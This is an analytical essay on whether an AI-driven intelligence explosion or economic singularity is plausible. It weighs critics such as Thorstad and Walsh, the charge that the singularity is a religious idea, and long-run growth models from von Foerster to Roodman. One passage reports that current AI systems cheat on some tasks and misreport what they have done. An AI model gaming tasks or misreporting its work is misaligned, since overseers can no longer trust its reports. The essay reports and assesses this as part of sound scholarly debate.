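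Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They think that with full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

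Harder problems slow an explosion but don't necessarily prevent it. The outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the workforce would grow faster in three areas of AI research, but these estimates come from limited historical data and assume that machines do all the research.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

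Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But his example supports a weaker conclusion, because AI research sped up tenfold would still make a decade of progress in a year.

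The slow part may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which only humans can do some of the tasks. As technology improves, research capacity comes to depend on whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the decline in the human-only share. In such a model, a few human-only tasks need not prevent an explosion if machines keep taking them over quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

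Experiments may be a more serious obstacle than human labour. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers who share the same computers can't all run large experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Training a leading model would also still take months, however quickly its designers think.

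Within its scope, Thorstad's point about physical limits is hard to dispute. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Any growth subject to these limits must eventually slow.

But this doesn't show how soon, since software can improve while hardware stays the same. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence is physically possible on far less power than a data centre uses. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but few advocates of the singularity expect that. The limits would rule out superintelligence only if they were close to the human level, and Thorstad offers no evidence that they are.

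### Large increases in computing, small gains in ability

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in each field.

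This is good evidence that hardware trends alone don't guarantee an intelligence explosion, but gains that are linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as in Yudkowsky's example of chess ratings. Thorstad replies that advocates are free to propose a measure that does show consistent exponential growth.

One candidate measure of AI's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. Chan and colleagues say that the best systems could complete only seconds-long tasks in AI research in 2023 and can now complete some that take experts hours or days, which is more than a hundredfold increase in about three years. This increase doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because companies also used much more computing power over those years, and a system that completes tasks a hundred times longer is not obviously a hundred times more intelligent. But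 he can no longer say that nobody has proposed a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially.

### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's proportionality thesis rests mainly on the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about whether returns stay high later. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers, and it isn't clear that the machines he designed could design anything.

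These replies refute the example but weaken the wider argument less, because a loop can also accelerate when the number of researchers grows, even if the new researchers are no cleverer than earlier ones.

Bostrom's argument has more parts. He says that intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", which is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If effort is high while recalcitrance is low, intelligence explodes. Thorstad goes through Bostrom's five reasons for expecting low recalcitrance:

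- Programmers could quickly improve the first working copy of a human brain.
- An AI could learn from far more data, such as the whole Library of Congress.
- It could run on better hardware.
- A single clever insight about software might be enough to produce superintelligence.
- An AI might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself.

Thorstad finds the suggestions about brain copies, data and hardware plausible, but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough. He says the other two suggestions merely restate what Bostrom hopes to prove.

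To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. He bases this on Moore's law, supposing that computers' capacity has doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, as the 18-fold rise in chip researchers shows, and that more transistors do not mean proportionately more intelligence. He concludes that hardware has become harder to improve.

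The objection about effort is weakened by Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, because the 18-fold increase is in the effort needed per doubling of chip density. Chips became about three million times denser between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as much density as one in 1971, for 18 times the research. By Bostrom's definition, hardware became more than a hundred thousand times easier to improve. If intelligence rose in step with hardware, his growth curve would still be hyperbolic after correcting for the extra researchers.

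Thorstad's other objection is stronger. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then each unit of intelligence took 18 times as much research by the end, and Bostrom has no historical support for falling recalcitrance.

### Walsh's arguments

Walsh argues that speed is not enough, using Vinge's example of a sped-up dog, which would still be only a fast dog. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that machines may also have better ways of representing the world, which would improve the quality of their thought as well as its speed. Walsh's argument also depends on starting with a dog. A competent scientist who was sped up could do a century's thinking in a year, though not a century's experiments.

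Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they thought, and AI will probably do the same. But human ability matters in practice because humans currently do most of the difficult work in AI research. A machine that matched them at this work could replace them in large numbers, even if human intelligence were not otherwise special. Walsh answers that this assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine, and that even a superhuman machine might not be able to set off a runaway process. Both points are fair, and only experience can settle them.

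Two of his arguments concern possible limits on intelligence. Complex systems often have limits, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can apparently maintain, and intelligence may have one too. He sees no reason to think humans are close to that limit, but little reason to think it is far above us either. Some problems are also too hard for any ordinary computer, however fast, and some have no general method of solution.

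Limits on what machines can compute would be an objection to superintelligence if they turned out to be low, but the existence of hard problems doesn't show that they are. No chess program plays perfectly, yet programs have been far stronger than any human for many years. A machine could leave the impossible problems unsolved, as people do, and still do much better science than people can.

Walsh also expects diminishing returns, partly because of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to all six of Walsh's arguments. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year before Walsh, but he had also considered the evidence on the other side and leaned towards expecting a singularity. The two researchers could start from similar objections and reach opposite conclusions because most of the objections identify something that could slow growth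 without estimating by how much.

### The objections about speed in 1998

Hanson had disputed Yudkowsky's view that AI advanced through a few great breakthroughs on the Extropians' list in September 1998. He argued that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI programming as the experts. Because this was plainly false, he concluded that AI depends on many small insights that take years to accumulate.

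John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but researchers began to find them astronomically faster. This is a good reply because automated researchers could look for many insights at once, and each could pass on what it learned without years of teaching. Hanson's argument makes it less likely that one brilliant idea in a basement will change everything, but a large automated workforce doesn't need such an idea. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still expects intelligence to improve through "lots of little things", though he would like to see examples of single large innovations that mattered a lot.

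He also doubted that faster thinking meant faster growth. Human progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and economic growth barely changed over several decades in which computers became vastly faster. He argued that faster-thinking machines would make some kinds of work cheaper, which would raise output once but not make it grow faster afterwards.

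Hal Finney replied that there might still be too little computing power to make a difference, and that its effect could become large once machines did most of the world's thinking. Hanson answered that if total thinking power then grew at the rate of computing power, it would double about every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The exchange gives reason to doubt that growth simply follows processor speed. But the gain from faster machines is one-off only if those machines don't improve their successors. And if earlier accelerations came from more people sharing more ideas, as Hanson thought, a rapidly growing population of machine researchers might well cause another.

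Max More, co-founder of *Extropy*, expected a surge rather than a singularity. He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and would have to wait for experimental results. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. Hanson similarly pointed out that people have always had more new ideas than they could put into practice.

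Vinge thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend on the people left behind. He also expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that even organisations with huge investments in old equipment would have to adopt them. Both predictions may eventually come true, but someone has to build the first factories and power stations in the existing economy, at something like its existing pace.

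A better reply is that an AI company can use an improved AI in its own research almost at once, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, though it could delay most of the effects. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much if they had to wait for experiments, materials and regulators. Although More allowed that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, he did not think these would amount to a break in history.

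### Sceptical claims that AI has overtaken

Some older objections relied on claims about what machines could not do. Hanson supported his case for small insights with the experience of Douglas Lenat, who had written EURISKO, an early program that discovered its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded that researchers already had most of the big ideas in AI, and that further progress depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge. He started the CYC project to collect them. Neural networks have since learned far more from ordinary text than anyone managed to enter by hand. Lenat was right that machines needed a vast number of small facts, but they could learn those facts themselves using a few general methods.

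Walsh mentions the objection that machines can't be creative, which Turing had already discussed. This objection is hard to maintain after AI's recent proofs in mathematics. Another objection came from More, who doubted that human-level AI would be any better at raising intelligence than human scientists had been. More may still be right about the step to superintelligence, but current systems already help to build more capable successors without matching people at everything.

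One of the arguments Walsh considered his strongest is harder to judge today. He distinguished being good at a task from being able to get better at it. Learning to recognise speech does not teach a system to improve machine learning, just as people find it much easier to acquire a skill than to become better learners. In 2016 he could write that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves", and that every improvement had come from human effort.

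The distinction is still sound, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. They still cheat on some tasks and misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced humans can solve in hours or days.

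Walsh's claim that only people improve AI is out of date, but he could still be right that the improvement won't run away. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger one, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

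## The charge that the singularity is a religious idea

Thorstad and Walsh dispute how fast machines would improve. Other critics ask why people believe in the singularity at all. They point out that it has a lot in common with religious prophecy: a transformation due soon, a new world, an escape from death and a being of vast power. From this they infer that people believe in it because it meets an emotional need, whatever the evidence. The science writer John Horgan put this bluntly in 2008, when he called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds". (The rapture, in some Christian teaching, is the moment when Jesus carries the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind.)

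The resemblance is easy to document. The inference is harder to support, because a belief can be comforting and also true.

### Doubts among the singularity's own supporters

Some people who took the singularity seriously had raised the same worry ten years before Horgan. In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, the science-fiction writer David Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for a higher state of being. People had mostly sought that state through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline, but in the past century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill, which Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". He counted Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s among its earlier forms. He noticed that such dreams often come with contempt for ordinary society, which is often unkind to clever people.

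Brin nevertheless thought a singularity very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly, he wrote, that only a rapid growth in wisdom could prevent disaster. He also cited some evidence that people were becoming better educated. But his first reason is only a reason to hope for a singularity, and is a good example of the wishful thinking that critics suspect.

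The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", admitted that people had heard this sort of thing before in "religious revelations of End Time and Rapture". He regretted that the forecast dates fell so close to those proposed by the superstitious. He asked whether it was all a delusion about a god in the machine, and said the idea called for hard thinking instead of reverence. But he also wrote that science promises to deliver what religions have only preached. He therefore accepted that science and religion offer much the same hopes, and claimed only that science is a better way to fulfil them.

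Max More found "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in the idea of the singularity, and thought its attraction was a reason to examine it critically. Another commentator wanted to rename it "the transcendence" because the word "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies, but "transcendence" also has religious connotations.

A movement also formed around the idea. An Extropian known as Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, and the word later came to mean someone who works to bring it about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for singularitarians, which described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that was possible and would benefit the world. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year. The sociologist James Hughes lists "Singularitarian millennialism"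 as only one current of transhumanism, alongside libertarian, democratic and openly religious ones.

More returned to the subject in an exchange with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). He warned of "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the singularity as salvation and leave the work to others. He already knew advocates of life extension who apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought the danger was greatest when people considered the singularity inevitable and gave it a specific date.

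Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, but suggested that humans may wish for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". He didn't explain how people could have acquired a wish for an event so far in the future, and any believer could say that the same wish anticipates heaven. He also told More that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible", which makes passivity easier to excuse.

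More's account of his own life gives the critics better evidence. As a teenager he was interested in psychic phenomena, but learning science ended that interest, along with any belief in traditional religion. "With those paths to any form of transcendence closed", he writes, he concluded that people could go beyond their limits only through science and technology. This is one man's recollection, but it describes the substitution of technology for religion that the critics allege.

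### Geraci on apocalyptic themes

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most careful comparison. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds the same pattern in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. In these books, the source of alienation is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The new world is cyberspace, where uploaded minds live forever alongside superintelligent machines and powerful computers resurrect the dead by simulating them. The evolution of technology guarantees this outcome, as God's plan does in the ancient texts. Geraci adds that Kurzweil doesn't hide the likeness, since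 he has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion.

Geraci contrasts these books with attitudes in Japan. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Neither Shinto nor Buddhism requires anyone to leave the body behind. Geraci concludes that a society's religious background affects what its people hope to get from machines, though he admits that little research has been done on this outside the West.

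His evidence supports a claim about what people hope for, and he is careful not to use it to judge whether those hopes are justified. He says the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding. A 2007 report by a committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity. Two years later Kurzweil and others founded Singularity University on a NASA site, with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

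The comparison also depends on which authors one chooses, and Geraci concentrates on those who promise the most. Good and Vinge thought that superhuman machines might be disastrous, and Hanson's economy of copied workers bears little resemblance to heaven. Some religious thinkers see important differences even in Kurzweil's case. As Geraci and Robinson recount, Noreen Herzfeld argued in 2002 that the advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most of what Christianity promises. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, takes the middle position that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

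### Bringsjord on belief without evidence

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord goes further than Geraci and argues that believers have no good grounds for their belief. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) describes three views of what is required to believe in something momentous and so far unseen. Rationalists ask for a proof or at least a convincing argument. Empiricists ask for direct perception. Fideists believe without evidence, or even against it. The paper argues that the abstract arguments for a singularity within a century fail, and that observation counts against the prediction because a bright toddler could hold a conversation far better than any machine. It therefore classes the believers as fideists. A longer version, written with Paul Bello, says that the singularity might still happen.

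Part of the case is an attack on Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI. If human minds can compute things that no ordinary computer can, an AI that runs on ordinary computers will never match them. Nobody can rule this out by logic alone, so the premise is not certain. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the singularity, replied that there is little reason to think minds work this way.

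But even if the premise is uncertain, believing it need not be an act of faith. Someone who expects a major earthquake in California this century has no proof and hasn't seen the earthquake, but has good geological reasons. The Bringsjords' framework allows for a moderate rationalism that accepts less than proof, and the earthquake forecast might well meet that standard. Whether belief in the singularity meets it depends on how good the arguments for it are, so critics who call the belief fideistic still have to examine those arguments.

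Vinge replied along similar lines that pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics. He thought people can rarely run decisive experiments on the future of technology, so they should describe several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some entrepreneurs had a little faith, since without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations.

Language models now converse far better than any small child. If toddlers' advantage over machines was evidence against the singularity in 2011, the loss of that advantage should count at least slightly in its favour. The longer version of the paper proposed another milestone, a machine that could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function, and current models do this easily. Neither success shows that machines will improve themselves without limit, but they do show that evidence can count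 for or against the forecast, even if some people who believed it in 2011 were not open to evidence.

### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader charge in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises. They argue that a group of overlapping movements drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that these movements descend from eugenics. They call the group TESCREAL, after the initials of its members:

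- transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism
- cosmism, which looks forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space
- Rationalism, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children, and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering offered a way to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two. Dürr's *Transhumanism* points out that Julian Huxley, who gave the movement its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to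 1962. Gebru and Torres also cite prejudiced statements by leading figures, and a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the first eugenicists. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the resulting AI systems harm marginalised groups while their makers talk about safety and benefiting humanity.

Gebru and Torres offer a new form of the religious comparison, saying that these movements expect AGI to bring either paradise or doom, and calling the two "sides of the same coin". *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, develops the point by arguing that fear of an apocalypse drives members of these movements to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. It adds that the humanity they hope to liberate doesn't really include Black and other marginalised people.

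The history is an embarrassment for transhumanism, and some of it bears directly on the singularity, since Good saw selective breeding as a fallback if machines could not start an intelligence explosion. But his argument about machines doesn't depend on any view about breeding or IQ. Whether AI can speed up AI research depends on how well it does the research, which can be measured without ranking people by intelligence. Gebru and Torres's main engineering objection doesn't depend on the history either, and it is a serious one. They say that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it will be used for.

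Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything that matters. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are to blame for deaths. They share some assumptions, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, but so do Republicans and Democrats, whom nobody treats as one party. Brennan says the real dispute is over facts, chiefly whether AI might wipe out humanity within decades. As for religion, atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that.

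### What the resemblance can show

The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a tiny, dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory partly because it resembled the biblical creation. Astronomers later accepted it because of what they observed. The same applies to the singularity. Horgan's attack appeared in a 2008 special report on the subject in *IEEE Spectrum*. According to Geraci, nearly all the contributors thought that a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. That estimate already looks much too long, and a reader who dismissed the subject as religion would have had no reason to revise it.

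Yudkowsky complains that many critics attack a thesis nobody argues for. He calls it "Apocalyptism", the idea that some nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" to happen. He says that people who dismiss the singularity as "geek religion" have usually missed all three of the actual arguments. His complaint is fair to people who have only read about the singularity in a newspaper, but not to Geraci, who describes Kurzweil's reasoning in detail, or to the Bringsjords, who attack a specific premise.

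Another reply is that many of those who now warn of an intelligence explosion, including Hinton and Bengio, do not welcome it. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast, but within a year of founding his institute he was worrying that a superintelligence might not be benevolent. People who believed in an intelligence explosion only because the idea comforted them would be unlikely to keep believing in it once it frightened them.

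Critics answer that religions have always had an apocalypse as well as a paradise. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, extends the comparison to "doomers", who expect a "quasi-magical" superintelligence to destroy everyone. The imagery is similar, but extending the comparison weakens the argument. If hope and fear are both signs of religious thinking, almost anyone who expects superintelligence to matter will show one of them, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish a well-founded warning from a baseless one.

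The charge is more useful where a forecast relies on the forecaster's judgement, as most forecasts of the date do. Good was 61 in 1978, the year he had once named for the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge would have been 85 in 2030, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. More, who guessed the middle of the century, noted that he would then be in his 80s or 90s and hoped he was being too pessimistic. All four could hope to live to the date they gave. This may be partly a coincidence, since people seldom write about events centuries away and Vinge took his range from estimates of computer hardware. But a person who hopes to be rescued from death has a strong motive to choose the earlier of two plausible dates, so the forecaster's confidence deserves little weight and the calculation needs checking.

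The charge is strongest against the promises of immortality and resurrection, which most resemble religion and which the arguments for an intelligence explosion do not support. An intelligence explosion could happen without the machines wanting to keep people alive, and a copy of someone's mind might not be that person. Moravec and Kurzweil think it would be, because they think a person is a pattern and not a particular body. Resurrecting the dead would also require enough information about each person to have survived somewhere for a computer to reconstruct them.

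## Does the long record of human growth point to a singularity?

In November 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* calculating that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The date was presumably a joke, but it came from a formula that fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The forecast wasn't wishful thinking either, since the three predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

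Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be an exception, because people can communicate. A large population that cooperates might be better at feeding itself and surviving than a small one, and so grow faster. They let the growth rate depend on a power of the population, fitted the result to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958, and got this formula, in which N is the world's population and t is the year:

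N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until a mathematical singularity in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. When the years left fall by half, the population doubles, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth.

The formula gives 2.79 billion people for 1960, while the real figure was 3.02 billion, according to the data in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It gives 26.6 billion for 2020, more than three times the real population.

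| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* points out that in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday, the population was still above the formula's prediction. But the growth rate had stopped rising long before then. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts its peak at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and it has since fallen by half. Under the formula, it would have kept rising to about 3 percent in 1994 and to 14 percent in 2020, which is faster than people can physically reproduce.

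Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, about five each on average in the 1960s and a little over two today. Von Foerster and his co-authors had wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just above two children, but most countries got most of the way to that size without one.

The paper also argued that its forecast was fairly safe because it extended the period covered by the data by only 4 percent, from 1958 to 2027. But the curve rises from under three billion people to infinity in those years, so nearly all of the growth it describes comes after the observed data.

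### Kremer's explanation

The economist Michael Kremer combined two older ideas to explain why more people should mean faster growth, which von Foerster's group had not done in any detail.

The first is that more people have more ideas. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, and everyone can use it at once. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population.

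The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows as technology improves. Better technology gives people more to eat, and more of their children survive, until population growth brings income per person back to where it was. If land accounts for a third of the value of production, as Kremer suggests, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people.

Together these mean that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's formula with the exponent rounded to 1.

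Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years. In his data, the population was about 125,000 at the start, growing by around 0.0003 percent a year. By 1960 it was three billion, growing by 2 percent a year. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population size explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The fit is less impressive than it sounds because the fast growth of the twentieth century dominates it. When Kremer gave more weight to the long early periods, population size still mattered but explained 62 percent of the variation.

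Kremer's more original test used regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the others. By 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about a third of a person and Australia less than a thirtieth. Their levels of technology followed the same order. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order by luck is 1 in 24.

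This is better evidence than a curve through guesses about prehistory, but it covers only a handful of regions, and they differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also underestimated population density in the Americas. After Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the real figure.

In Kremer's full model, unlike von Foerster's formula, the acceleration eventually ends. A population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than people can multiply, income per person starts to rise. Richer parents have fewer children, and population growth falls. In this account, prosperity ended the trend without any famine or collapse.

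### Hanson's eras

Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world economic output from two million years ago to the present. Output grows exponentially within each era until a new way of making a living takes over.

| Era | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
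|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

For comparison, Hanson notes that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years before people appeared.

The industrial figures look odd because his preferred formula treats the change from farming to industry as very gradual. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he took this as a midpoint on the way to doubling every 6.3 years. His formula implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year around 2020, but output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, which is growth of less than 4 percent a year.

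Hanson explains the jumps by proposing that some ways of growing become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. A new way starts in a small part of the economy and grows quickly there until it is large enough to speed up the rest. He suggests that science was one such part. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy was then taking around a century to double.

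If there is another jump and it is as large as earlier ones, Hanson calculates that output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This figure is very sensitive to the details. A simpler formula that fits the data almost as well gives anything from under three weeks to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a post to the Extropians' list that June, he had estimated between one month and four years, and in the abstract of another version of the paper he gives the doubling time as days. He has only two or three past jumps to work from, so his method can suggest that another jump would be large but gives little indication of how large.

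The timing is at least as uncertain. In his preferred model, if the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. The simpler model gives 1963, 2032 or 2066.

Hanson's view, though often contrasted with the hyperbola, has a similar implication. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings and its doubling time is a hundred times shorter than the previous era's, each era is about a hundred times shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect this series to continue forever and asks only whether there might be one more era. The two views differ on how much warning people would get, since hyperbolic growth speeds up continuously, while growth within an era can look steady until the era ends.

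### Roodman's model

David Roodman, who studied the question for the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted a model that allowed for the lasting effects of chance events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets bigger, but random shocks keep pushing it up or down. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The estimates start with four million people living on the equivalent of about $400 a year each.

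He then ran the model thousands of times from the beginning to produce alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in others. The median date is 1527, so the real world has already gone longer without an explosion than at least half of the simulated histories.

Starting again from 2019, Roodman puts the median year in which output becomes infinite at 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either side. His model gives a 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> chance that this never happens. He doesn't believe that figure, and it isn't credible, because it assumes that the equation is right. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by his colleague Tom Davidson, reports a more usable version of the same forecast, in which the model gives even odds that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

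Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable. It didn't, but it let him check where the model fails. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and asked how likely the next figure was. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Three high results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past, which favours Hanson's view.

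World economic growth is still below the rate implied by Roodman's fitted curve. On that curve, output multiplies about sixtyfold each time the number of years left before 2047 shrinks by a factor of ten, which implies growth of more than 8 percent in 2026. The world economy is actually growing by roughly 3 percent a year.

Roodman also shows that the explosion doesn't depend on one particular curve. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. Investment is now four times as large, so each input goes from two units to six, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Standard economic models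 avoid this acceleration only because they assume that labour and technology grow at a fixed pace, however much the economy invests in them.

When Roodman added to his model the natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the long record shows an unstable system, which could go up or down, and that the infinities are a sign that the model stops working sometime before 2047. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

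### Garfinkel's doubts about the data

All these models depend on estimates for the distant past, such as the world's population in 5000 BC, which nobody counted. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Economists get ancient output figures mainly by multiplying population estimates by a subsistence income, so those figures aren't independent evidence.

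In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) reports that Kremer's estimates for the whole period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an old book. He also looked at archaeological datasets that economists hadn't used, and found that the better ones were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a single jump explains the data at least as well.

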